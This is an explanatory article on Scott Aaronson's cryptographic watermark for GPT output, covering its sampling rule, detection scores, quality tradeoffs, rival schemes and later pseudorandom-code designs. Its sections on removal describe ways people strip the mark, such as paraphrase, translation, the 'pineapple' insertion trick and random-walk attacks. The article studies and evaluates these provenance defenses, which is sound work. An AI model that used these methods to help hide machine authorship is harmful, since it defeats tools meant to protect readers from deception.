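# Scott Aaronson's cryptographic watermark for GPT text

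## Why Aaronson built a watermark at OpenAI

In 2022 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on leave at OpenAI from the University of Texas at Austin, designed a way to mark the text that a GPT model writes. A language model picks each word partly at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random numbers behind those picks with numbers computed from a secret key. Anyone with the key can later test a passage for the mark, which readers without the key don't notice. OpenAI built a prototype but did not deploy it. Google DeepMind put a closely related watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models and traced this family of watermarks back to Aaronson's proposal. Mistral has published a watermark that uses Aaronson's own sampling rule. OpenAI began marking ChatGPT text in the European Union in late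 2026, using a different method called textGrain.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. GPT's vocabulary in 2022 held about 100,000 of them. Given the text so far, the neural network computes the next-token distribution, which is a probability $p_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A separate, much simpler program then draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The longer text goes back into the network, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

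Aaronson's usual example is the phrase "The ball rolls down the". In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he puts the chance that the next word is "hill" at 90 percent. In ten runs, the model will probably write something else about once.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the program replaces each $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same at $T = 1$ and become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0$, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

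Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. In bits, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. If "hill" has a probability of 99 percent and one other token has the rest, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and a token that is certain gives none. A watermark like Aaronson's can hide a signal only in the choice among plausible tokens, so it can't hide one where the model has only one plausible continuation.

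Aaronson's scheme also uses a pseudorandom function (PRF), a tool from cryptography that takes a secret key and an input and returns a number, here between 0 and 1. The same key and input always give the same number, but nobody without the key can feasibly tell the outputs from truly random ones. As the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out, software seldom uses true randomness for sampling, so the scheme usually just replaces one pseudorandom source with another. The input to the function is a short run of the text, five tokens long in the prototype. Anyone with the key can therefore recompute the numbers from the finished text, without the prompt or the model's probabilities.

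### From quantum computing to GPT

Aaronson's field is quantum computing. He had known since about 2005 of people who feared that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, but he kept his distance from their cause. In *OpenAI!*, the 17 June blog post announcing his leave, Aaronson (2022) recalled his objection: even if he granted the danger, what did they want him to do about it today?

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson argued that a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because researchers need an outside check to learn when they have gone wrong. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, had seemed to him to have neither. Without either, a field risks working on whatever its most influential members call important. GPT-3 and the image model DALL-E changed his mind, since researchers could now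 try a safeguard on a real system and see whether it worked.

The job began with an exchange on Aaronson's blog. Readers asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, and he replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that looked answerable and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he meant it. Leike's team hoped that complexity theory would help, particularly theorems about interactive proofs, which show how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The June announcement mentioned several possible projects, including a theory of learning in settings where one wrong query can kill the learner, but it did not mention watermarking.

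In July 2022, trolls spent a week posting hostile comments on Aaronson's blog, many under the names and email addresses of real academics. Aaronson reported in *A low-tech solution* that some of those academics' closest colleagues had felt sure the comments were genuine. He came to suspect that one person was behind most of the attack, and he saw the irony of enduring it just as he started a job that involved thinking about the misuse of language models. A language model that imitates anyone's style on request could cause far more confusion than one person could.

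In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aaronson credited the impersonators with partly inspiring an "aha" moment that summer. The simplest watermark would nudge the model's probabilities towards certain word combinations, which could reduce the quality of the text. The scheme took its final shape in the fall, when Aaronson realized, to the surprise of some colleagues, that he could plant a signal without changing the probabilities.

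Aaronson wanted a project that OpenAI could deploy in GPT or another current system, that addressed a real safety worry, and to which theoretical computer science could contribute. He had worried that no such project existed. Watermarking qualified because it changes only the sampling step. Nobody can yet prove much about what happens inside a large neural network, but Aaronson could treat the network as a black box and prove theorems about the watermark, which is a wrapper around it.

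### Misuse that depends on concealment

The safety concern was misuse, and Aaronson told his audience that most of the nefarious uses of GPT he could think of require hiding its part in them. A tool that exposes GPT's part would therefore work against most of them at once. A student who hands in an essay written by GPT has to pass it off as their own work. A government could use GPT to flood blogs with comments supporting the invasion of Ukraine, without paying for a building full of trolls, but it needs readers to take the comments for the opinions of real people. Someone who uses GPT to mimic another person's writing and incriminate them needs the forgery to look human.

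Aaronson's slides for a May 2023 talk in Montenegro, *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), have a question mark after "most". Some serious harms need no concealment, and someone making a bomb does not care whether the instructions carry a watermark. In the same interview in which he made the case for watermarking, Aaronson worried about GPT giving bomb-making advice and helping people find security holes in software. The argument is strongest for deception aimed at readers, which is a large category. He told Axios that academic cheating is probably the most common use of language models of this kind, but not the most serious.

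Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment had a different complaint, that catching undergraduates seemed irrelevant to stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, he answered that watermarking raises the general question of in what sense anyone can mark an AI so that its outputs always remain recognizable as its own. He had earlier told Filan, more broadly, that people who cannot keep GPT from misbehaving in small ways have little hope of controlling something far more capable. That is a decent reason to work on near-term safety, but it would support almost any near-term project equally well.

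### Logs and classifiers

OpenAI had a more obvious way than watermarking to find out whether GPT had written something. Everything GPT produced passed through OpenAI's servers, so the company could store all of it and look up any suspicious passage.

Aaronson's main objection was privacy. Even if the service answered only yes or no, a user could probe what other people had been asking GPT to write. Filan suggested storing a hash of each text, a scrambled code computed from it, instead of the text itself, as websites do with passwords. But a hash of three paragraphs would no longer match if somebody removed one of them or changed a few words. The service would have to match snippets, and the more snippets it matched, the more it would reveal about other users.

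Aaronson's second objection to the database concerned highly probable text. If GPT has ever listed the first hundred prime numbers, the database will contain that list, and a match does not show where a particular copy came from. A watermark cannot identify the author of such a list either, because the list has almost no entropy. But the watermark detector finds no signal in that case, whereas the database returns a match that could incriminate an innocent person. Aaronson still thought OpenAI should keep logs for safety purposes, and that a criminal investigation might have to rely on them.

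The other approach was to train a classifier, a model that learns from examples to tell human text from machine text. Edward Tian, an undergraduate at Princeton, had released one called GPTZero, and Aaronson recalled that so many teachers tried it that the server crashed. OpenAI released its own classifier on 31 January 2023. Aaronson mistakenly called it "DetectGPT" in the AXRP interview, but its only name was "AI classifier". He was one of its four listed authors, along with Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the engineer who built the watermark prototype.

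*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a detection method from Stanford that needs no trained classifier. It relies on the idea that a model's own text sits near a local peak of probability. The program makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and uses the suspected model to calculate how probable each one is. If nearly every alteration makes the passage less probable, the model probably wrote it. Alterations to human text sometimes raise the probability and sometimes lower it.

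OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that its classifier caught 26 percent of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English passages and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human-written ones. At those rates, if 20 of a class's 100 essays were written by AI, the tool would flag about five of them and about seven of the human-written ones. It was also very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, and OpenAI advised against using it on languages other than English. The company withdrew it on 20 July 2023, less than six months after its release, citing its low accuracy.

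Aaronson expected classifiers to remain unreliable. People had already gotten detectors to attribute the Declaration of Independence and parts of the Bible to a bot. More fundamentally, language models are meant to predict what a human would write, so as they improve, the differences that classifiers rely on should shrink, and developers would have to keep improving their classifiers just to maintain their accuracy.

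The evidence on that prediction is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues scored their detection method on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On one set of texts, the score fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for a model with over ten times as many parameters, broadly as Aaronson predicted. On news articles, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. Later models have been easier to detect than he feared. By August 2026 he was sending colleagues who suspected cheating to Pangram, a detector that does not use watermarks. One explanation, which a reader quoted in the comments on his blog, is that developers now train their models to prefer certain kinds of answers and those preferences show in the prose, whereas GPT-3 imitated the range of human writing and was harder to detect.

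So the cat-and-mouse argument looks weaker now than it did in 2023. The better reason to prefer a watermark is that its false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts the detector wrongly flags, follows from the mathematics of random numbers. A classifier's makers have to measure that rate on samples of human writing, and it can be different for kinds of writers the samples didn't include.

### Talks in place of a paper

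Aaronson first described the project publicly in November 2022, in his lecture to the University of Texas's Effective Altruism club. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. He explained the easy case, in which several tokens are equally likely, and promised details of the general case soon. He also said that Kirchner had a working prototype and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough to get "a reasonable signal", but he gave no error rate for that figure.

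Within months the problem was widely known. In early 2023 *South Park* ran an episode in which a school hires a robed wizard whose falcon caws at text written by ChatGPT, and Aaronson told Filan that it was surreal to watch his own job on the show. In that interview, which came out in April 2023, he gave the general rule for choosing tokens and the score for detecting the watermark. He also said that OpenAI was still weighing whether to put the prototype into production and that he was working on a paper. His Montenegro slides in May again listed the paper as "in preparation".

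Aaronson also lectured at the UT Austin Machine Learning Laboratory that spring. In his August 2023 post *Palate cleanser*, he linked to the video and slides of a talk on watermarking at the Simons Institute in Berkeley and announced a plenary lecture at the cryptography conference Crypto 2023. In October he gave a public lecture for the Stanford Mathematics Research Center. His planned one-year leave stretched to two, and in May 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he hoped to use his last months at the company "shepherding watermarking toward deployment". He was still speaking on the subject in 2025, at a watermarking workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and at the UK AI Security Institute's alignment workshop.

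Aaronson never published his paper on the watermark. In August 2026, he admitted in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he had "shirked" his duty to publish. He explained that by the time he sat down to write, the field seemed to have absorbed his scheme and moved beyond it.

Aaronson's watermark is one of the best-known ideas in its field, but later authors have to cite talks and slides for it. Jeremy Goldwasser, in *Watermarking Notes*, calls the method unpublished and refers readers to the Simons talk. Fu (2024), in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, notes that the original slides contained no proofs. Fernandez and colleagues worked out some proofs, and Fu wrote simpler ones for beginners.

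## How the scheme chooses words and detects them later

### Picking the next token

For each candidate token $i$, the server takes the N-gram, or run of N tokens, that would end with that candidate. In the prototype, the N-gram is the last four tokens of the text plus the candidate. The PRF turns the N-gram into a number $r_i$, and the server picks the token with the largest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for that token.

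The exponent keeps unlikely tokens rare. For a token with a probability of 1 percent, the exponent is 100, so an $r_i$ of 0.9 shrinks to 0.00003, and even 0.99 shrinks to 0.37. The scheme picks such a token only when its $r_i$ is very close to 1. Aaronson told Filan that finding the rule was a calculus problem in which he wrote down the properties he wanted and worked backwards.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the PRF gives them the numbers 0.4 and 0.9. Then $0.4^{1/0.7} \approx 0.27$ and $0.9^{1/0.3} \approx 0.70$. The second value is larger, so the scheme picks the less likely token. If the first token's number is $r_1$, the scheme picks the second token whenever its number is above $r_1^{3/7}$, which is about 0.68 here. This threshold averages exactly 0.7 over all possible values of $r_1$, so the scheme picks the second token 30 percent of the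 time, matching its probability.

The general proof takes only a few lines. Treat the $r_i$ as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which is how they look to anyone without the key, and set $E_i = -\ln r_i$. The largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ belongs to the token with the smallest $E_i/p_i$. The chance that $E_i$ exceeds $x$ is the chance that $r_i$ is below $e^{-x}$, which is $e^{-x}$. So the chance that $E_i/p_i$ exceeds $x$ is $e^{-p_i x}$. Token $i$ wins if its value lands at some $x$ and every other token's value is larger:

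$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty p_i e^{-p_i x} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-p_j x}\,dx = \int_0^\infty p_i e^{-x}\,dx = p_i$$

The middle step works because the probabilities add up to 1.

Statisticians already knew this way of sampling as the Gumbel-max trick. In that version, the program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, $-\ln(-\ln r_i)$, to each $\ln p_i$ and picks the token with the largest total. Fu shows step by step that the two rules always pick the same token. Most later papers therefore call the scheme the Gumbel watermark.

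### Scoring a finished text

To test a passage, the key holder splits it into tokens, recomputes $r$ for the N-gram ending in each one, and adds up $\ln(1/(1-r))$ to get a score. The sum doesn't use the probabilities $p_i$, so the detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. In the example above, the winning token adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ to the score, while the losing token would have added 0.51. Because the score is a sum, the detector can also test parts of a long document separately. Aaronson suggested in his 2022 lecture that this could show which parts of a text probably came from GPT.

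In unmarked text, the key did not influence the words, so each $r$ is uniform. The score per token then has an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1. A text of $n$ tokens scores about $n$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$.

In marked text the winning numbers tend to be larger. If two tokens are equally likely, the winner's $r$ is just the larger of two random numbers, and with $k$ equally likely tokens it is the largest of $k$. The average score per token is then the harmonic number $H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$. For unequal probabilities, the chance that a winning token $i$ has an $r$ below $x$ is $x^{1/p_i}$, a result that Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, credits to Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. The average score per token becomes

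$$\sum_i p_i H(1/p_i), \qquad H(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{j} - \frac{1}{j+x}\right)$$

where the second formula extends the harmonic numbers to arguments that aren't whole numbers. If one token is certain, the average is $H(1) = 1$, the same as in unmarked text.

### How much text the detector needs

If a model faces two equally likely tokens at every step, the mean score per marked token is $H(2) = 1.5$. So 200 marked tokens score about 300, while 200 unmarked tokens score 200 ± 14, a gap of seven standard deviations. A gap of four standard deviations would need only 64 tokens.

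Now suppose that at every step one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent. The mean falls to $0.99\,H(1.0101) + 0.01\,H(100) \approx 1.048$. Marked text scores only about 0.048 more per token than unmarked text, and the gap doesn't reach four standard deviations until roughly 6,900 tokens. Even at that length, a detector with its threshold halfway between the two means would misjudge 2 or 3 percent of marked texts and 2 or 3 percent of unmarked ones. Nearly all of the signal comes from the one token in a hundred where the unlikely candidate was chosen. That candidate can only be chosen when its $r$ is close to 1, so it adds more than 5 to the score on average.

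The signal grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the noise grows only with its square root. Halving the signal per token therefore means quadrupling the text. Aaronson's theorem puts this in terms of entropy. If $\delta$ is the average entropy per token and $\alpha$ is the error probability that the detector may have, the number of tokens it needs grows as

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\delta^2}$$

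Confidence is cheap by comparison: cutting the error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length.

Entropy is a useful measure of the signal's strength because it bounds the signal from above and below. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) proves that the average excess score per token lies between $(\pi^2/6 - 1)\,\delta \approx 0.645\,\delta$ and $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the entropy in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.693 nats and an excess of 0.5. The 99/1 split has an entropy of 0.056 nats and an excess of 0.048.

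These bounds give a rough idea of the entropy that Aaronson's figure of a few hundred tokens implies. At 300 tokens, a gap of four standard deviations requires an excess of about 0.23 per token, which corresponds to an average entropy between a third and a half of a bit. That is much more than in the 99/1 case and much less than in a coin toss.

The entropy limit applies to any watermark that picks tokens one at a time and leaves their probabilities unchanged. Lattimore proves that such a watermark needs at least $\ln(1/4\alpha)/\delta$ tokens, even if the detector knows the model. For the 99/1 split and an error rate of 2.5 percent, that is about 41 tokens. A better test might therefore need fewer than 6,900 tokens, but a real detector may not be able to reach 41.

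Raising the temperature adds entropy, which strengthens the mark. Fernandez and colleagues measured this on answers from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with a threshold set to flag one unmarked text in 100,000 and a PRF that used only the previous token. The detector caught 35 percent of marked answers at a temperature of 0.8, 66 percent at 1.0 and 77 percent at 1.1. The detector can't distinguish a missed answer from human writing, so a low score is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

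### Does the watermark cost nothing in quality?

Aaronson told Filan that his scheme works with "zero degradation of the model output quality", and that a user would have to break the PRF to tell marked text from ordinary text. The proof above supports this for a single token whose numbers are fresh. But the key stays the same across requests, so a repeated N-gram always gets the same number instead of a fresh one.

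At a temperature of 1, GPT would normally write different poems in response to identical requests, but with the watermark and no other source of randomness, it writes the same poem every time. A user can notice the repetition by making the same request twice. Averaged over all possible keys, each poem still has the same probability as it would without the watermark, but a company doesn't draw a new key for every request.

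Repetition also causes trouble within a single answer. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) object that schemes like Aaronson's bias the text towards particular word sequences. They found the bias clearly noticeable with prompts such as "Give me a list of 20 movies", and saw some tokens recur far too often. Lists are a hard case because the same few tokens can precede many of the items, and the PRF then favors the same continuations each time, whereas ordinary sampling would make a fresh draw. They call a watermark distortion-free only if the whole answer has the same distribution as the original model's, which is not true of Aaronson's scheme. Basing the PRF on more of the preceding tokens makes repeats rarer but makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

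Aaronson knew that his basic scheme was deterministic. In the same interview, he suggested blending it with normal generation so that some of the randomness is real. Filan gave the example of marking only half of the N-grams. This restores some variety but halves the signal, so the detector needs four times as much text, or 256 tokens instead of 64 in the coin-toss case.

Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which keeps Aaronson's sampling rule but takes the random numbers from a long secret list instead of computing them from the preceding words. Each answer starts at a random place in the list and, if the list is long enough, never uses an entry twice. The detector isn't given the starting place, so it has to search the list for the stretch that best fits the text, which takes longer as the list grows.

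In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter standard called undetectability. Without the key, nobody should be able to tell the watermarked model from the original by any feasible test, however many requests they make. Aaronson's scheme fails this standard if someone sends the same prompt twice. Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid the problem by computing the random numbers from a whole block of preceding text and making the block longer where entropy is low, so that the same block almost never occurs twice. Researchers disagree about how well their watermark survives editing. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) credits it as the first undetectable scheme with any provable robustness, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues call it "not robust" because changing one token in a block destroys the signal in the next.

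The distortion had little effect on accuracy when Fernandez and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on six standard benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming. The model averaged 20.5 without a watermark and 20.4 with Aaronson's, using a context of four tokens as in his prototype. Models with 13 and 30 billion parameters showed equally small differences. But these tests count correct answers and would not reveal a loss of variety. When the same researchers shortened the context, they saw more repetition, and some of the output became unusable. "Zero degradation" is therefore a fair description of Aaronson's scheme for short answers to varied questions, but it is wrong for lists and for users who regenerate a response to get a different one.

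### The green-list alternative

The best-known alternative from the same period, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, directly changes the model's probabilities. Their program uses the key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary, perhaps a quarter, on a "green list". It then raises the model's raw score for every green token by a fixed amount before sampling as usual. The detector counts the green tokens and checks whether there are more than chance would produce.

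A boost of 2 raises a green token's probability from 50 to 88 percent when the only alternative is an equally likely token that isn't green. If the green token starts at 1 percent and the alternative at 99 percent, the same boost raises the green token to about 7 percent. The boost can therefore make the text worse, because in the second case the model picks a poor word about seven times as often as it should. On the benchmarks above, the green list cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 20.5 to 19.1.

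In return, the operator can strengthen the signal as far as text quality allows. In Aaronson's scheme, the operator can adjust the strength only through the temperature. In the chatbot test described earlier, Aaronson's mark reached 66 percent detection at a temperature of 1, while a green list reached 77 percent with a boost of 3 and 88 percent with a boost of 4. Because sampling stays random, the green list also lets the model give different answers to the same prompt. Kuditipudi and colleagues nevertheless criticize both schemes for favoring certain word sequences.

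### False positives and newer tests

Early watermark detectors miscalculated their false positive rate because they treated the total score of unmarked text as if it followed a bell curve. Fernandez and colleagues tested this on 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, with ten different keys, and found far more false positives than the bell curve predicted.

Part of the error came from using a bell curve. The total score of $n$ unmarked tokens follows a gamma distribution, which makes high scores more likely. For an unmarked passage of 200 tokens to score 300, the bell curve puts the odds at less than one in a trillion, but the gamma distribution puts them at about one in 3 billion. The rest of the error came from repetition. A phrase that occurs five times brings the same $r$ values five times, and a naive detector counts them as five independent pieces of evidence. For one Wikipedia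 passage full of repeated tokens, a green-list detector calculated the odds of a chance result as one in $10^{21}$. With the gamma distribution, and with each N-gram counted only once, the measured rates matched the theory.

In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much repeated text raises the false positive rate. In artificial text where 15 to 20 percent of the material was repeated, detectors with a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent flagged about 3 percent of unmarked texts. Dropping the repeats brought the rate back to about 1 percent. The researchers also proved that dropping them loses very little information for the Gumbel watermark, since a repeated $r$ adds almost no new information. On 2,000 samples of human writing, the false positive rate after removing repeats stayed between 0.6 and 1.4 percent.

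Lattimore's test replaces $\ln(1/(1-r))$ in the score with $1/\sqrt{1-r}$, capped so that no single token can dominate the total. This gives even more weight to numbers very close to 1, which are the numbers unlikely tokens have when they are chosen. If the same low-entropy choice comes up at every step, the text needed for detection grows roughly as one over the entropy, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of one over the entropy squared. When the unlikely token's probability falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the text Aaronson's score needs grows from 6,900 tokens to about 315,000, a 46-fold increase. Lattimore's theory predicts an increase closer to tenfold for his test.

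In brief trials, Lattimore's test beat Aaronson's simple sum from 2022 on artificial examples of this kind but did slightly worse on actual text. His analysis suggests a reason. When most tokens are nearly certain and a few are highly uncertain, the new test has no advantage in theory and incurs an extra logarithmic factor. He also proves that, under simplifying assumptions, no watermark of this type can do much better than his test if the detector has no access to a model.

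Larger gains are possible if the detector can estimate where the model had more than one likely next token. Suppose one token in ten is a coin toss and the other nine are certain. Aaronson's score needs about 6,400 tokens to reach a gap of four standard deviations, because the certain tokens add noise but no signal. A detector that could ignore them would need only the 64 coin tosses, or 640 tokens of text. Cai and colleagues tried a version of this idea by feeding the text, without its prompt, back into the small model that had written it and weighting the score by the estimated probabilities. Their detector consistently missed fewer marked texts than earlier ones. But unlike Aaronson's, it has to run a language model on every passage it checks.

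## What removes or forges the watermark

### Light editing and the choice of N

The detector's score is a sum over N-grams, so an edit weakens the watermark only in the N-grams it changes. In Aaronson's prototype, where N is 5, replacing one token changes the N-gram that ends in it and the next four. On average, those five N-grams then add no more to the score than they would in unmarked text.

An N-gram survives only if all five of its tokens do. If an editor replaces 10 percent of the tokens at random, about 59 percent of the N-grams survive ($0.9^5$). At 25 percent, about 24 percent survive ($0.75^5$). In the earlier coin-toss case, where two tokens are always equally likely, the gap of seven standard deviations for a 200-token text falls to about 4.2 after the lighter edit and 1.7 after the heavier one. With a threshold that flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector would still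 catch more than nine in ten of the lightly edited texts, but only about a quarter of the heavily edited ones. Detection of OpenAI's newer textGrain watermark drops to 17 percent after 25 percent of the words are changed, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that the signal also survives if someone inserts or deletes a few words or rearranges some sentences. Shuffling sentences of 20 tokens breaks only the N-grams that cross a sentence boundary, about four per sentence, so about 80 percent of all N-grams survive.

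A smaller N makes the watermark tougher. For the same 200-token text, the gap in standard deviations would be:

| Tokens replaced | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

These figures assume that no N-gram occurs twice, which is unrealistic for small N. At N = 1, every word has one permanent number, so the key favors the same words in every text. Filan pointed out that an N of 500 would make it impossible to recognize a 20-token excerpt.

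Aaronson's rule of thumb was to choose the n-gram length, N, by guessing how heavily people will edit the text. If they might change one word in every K, N should be as large as possible while staying below K, because a larger N makes the watermark harder to notice. For example, changing every tenth word leaves half of the 5-grams intact, but changing every fifth word leaves none.

### Paraphrase and translation

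The PRF works on exact tokens, so replacing "big" with "large" produces an unrelated number. When another model rewrites a whole passage, it picks the words without Aaronson's key. Translation replaces nearly every token. Aaronson conceded in the 2022 lecture that if someone used another AI to paraphrase GPT's output, "we're not going to be able to detect that". A few months later he told Filan that he also had no defense against a student who asks for a term paper in French and puts it through Google Translate.

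OpenAI later appeared more optimistic. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company described its text watermark as effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing". But it called the method less robust against "globalized tampering", which included translation and "rewording with another generative model", and said that this made the watermark trivial for bad actors to circumvent. The two accounts agree if OpenAI's "paraphrasing" means rewording a phrase here and there, because Aaronson's concession was about wholesale paraphrasing.

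A paraphrase often weakens the watermark without removing it, because some strings of words stay intact. If a fifth of the N-grams survive, the signal per token is a fifth as strong and the detector needs 25 times as much text. In the coin-toss case, that means 1,600 tokens instead of 64, which is feasible for a long report but not for a one-page essay.

A user can also get the model to break up the N-grams. In his May 2023 slides, Aaronson gives the example of a user who asks for an essay on feminism in Shakespeare with the word "pineapple" between every two words. Deleting the pineapples removes all the N-grams that carried the signal, although GPT chose every word of the essay. OpenAI mentioned the same trick with a special character in its 2024 statement.

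The slides list three possible countermeasures, all with drawbacks. One is for OpenAI to filter out requests that try to evade the watermark, as it does requests for bomb-making instructions. The filter would sometimes refuse people who want an odd format for innocent reasons, and it could hardly block requests for essays in Spanish, which the slides also mention as a way around the watermark.

Applying the PRF to individual words would preserve the signal when the user removes the pineapples, but this is the N = 1 case, where the list of favored words never changes. Someone who collected enough output could begin to work out that list from word frequencies. The remaining proposal was to have GPT find "the actual intended essay" inside its output and watermark that. This would take extra computation, and because the server picks tokens one at a time, GPT would have to guess the user's intention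 before the answer was complete.

Wider adoption of watermarks helps a little. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a translation by Claude carries Claude's own watermark, since Claude chooses every word. Someone who uses Claude to remove another model's watermark therefore replaces it with Claude's, although a reader would need access to Claude's detector to find it. If the rewriting model has no watermark, the new text won't have a detectable one either.

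Anthropic also accepts that replacing every word removes the mark, but adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point when a person rewrites the draft, but it does not apply when a second model does.

### Marking ideas instead of words

Aaronson proposed marking something that survives paraphrase and translation. In 2022 he hoped to mark DALL-E's images at the level of concepts, because marks in the pixels are too easy to remove. In his October 2025 talk, he asked whether a text watermark could work at "the level of the underlying ideas", and how to define that mathematically. He did not know the answers, but he named Christ, Gunn, Zamir and the computer scientist Boaz Barak as people working on the problem.

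Such a mark would have to influence what the text says. An essay involves hundreds of choices between words but far fewer choices of example or argument, so there is probably less entropy to work with. Aaronson had also told Filan that a model might have a style distinctive enough to survive translation, but he questioned whether anyone would want GPT to be limited to one way of writing.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman, Barak and colleagues, 2023) makes an argument that also covers watermarks in a text's ideas. The paper calls a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge how well a text answers the prompt and can also make small random changes that have some chance of preserving quality and that, over many steps, can lead from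 one good answer to any other.

The proof uses a random walk through the good answers to a prompt. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of these answers as watermarked. The attacker starts from a watermarked answer, makes random changes, and keeps only those that don't lower its quality. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting answer, so it is probably unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the text contains.

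This argument holds even if the new text doesn't mean the same as the old one. As Barak (2023) put it in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, the student doesn't care about the particular essay and just wants an A. A watermark that survived every faithful translation would still fail against someone willing to hand in a different essay.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than writing one. An attacker can even ask the watermarked model to grade the answers. The assumption about small changes fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but then there is no entropy for a watermark either. This is the strongest part of their case, since a watermark needs the same abundance of good answers that lets an attacker remove it. They also expect improvements in models to favour attackers, because a more capable model could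 follow extra conditions so narrow that only one good answer meets them.

The theorem is weaker on how many steps the attack needs. That number depends on how quickly the random changes erase the influence of the original text, and the theorem assumes a limit on that time. The researchers therefore tried the attack on text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One of their targets was the watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which uses Aaronson's sampling rule. The probability of getting the detection result by chance averaged below 1 in 5,000 before the attack and about 1 in 3 afterwards. GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that average covers only the successful attacks.

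The theorem still allows "weak" watermarks, which resist a specified set of changes. Aaronson's scheme is one. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can still keep a model's output out of training data and make cheating or misinformation harder, but that they can't stop a determined attacker.

### Codes that tolerate edits

Within those limits, later designs have stronger guarantees than Aaronson's. They use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed codes whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. A watermark can use a codeword as the random numbers with which the model chooses tokens, making the text a noisy copy of the codeword. Edits add more noise, but the decoder can tolerate some.

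In Christ and Gunn's design, replacing one word damages one symbol of the codeword, whereas in Aaronson's it changes five N-grams. Each answer gets a fresh codeword, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark is undetectable without the key and that it survives cropping and random substitutions and deletions affecting a fixed fraction of the text, however long the text is.

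People who want to remove a watermark choose their edits deliberately, and insertions and deletions shift everything after them out of position. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes a watermark that withstands such edits, but it needs far more entropy per word than ordinary text has. In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) estimate that ordinary text has about one bit per word. Their watermark is the first undetectable one to tolerate a constant rate of these edits at that level of entropy, and it does so even if the attacker has the detection key.

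The guarantee has two weak points. Its secrecy rests on a new conjecture that a codeword looks random after someone secretly shuffles its positions, relabels its symbols and adds noise. The researchers found that the method is insecure in general without all three steps. The rate of edits the watermark is guaranteed to survive also shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy cuts that rate about 128-fold. The watermark could survive more edits than this, but the theorem guarantees very little for predictable text.

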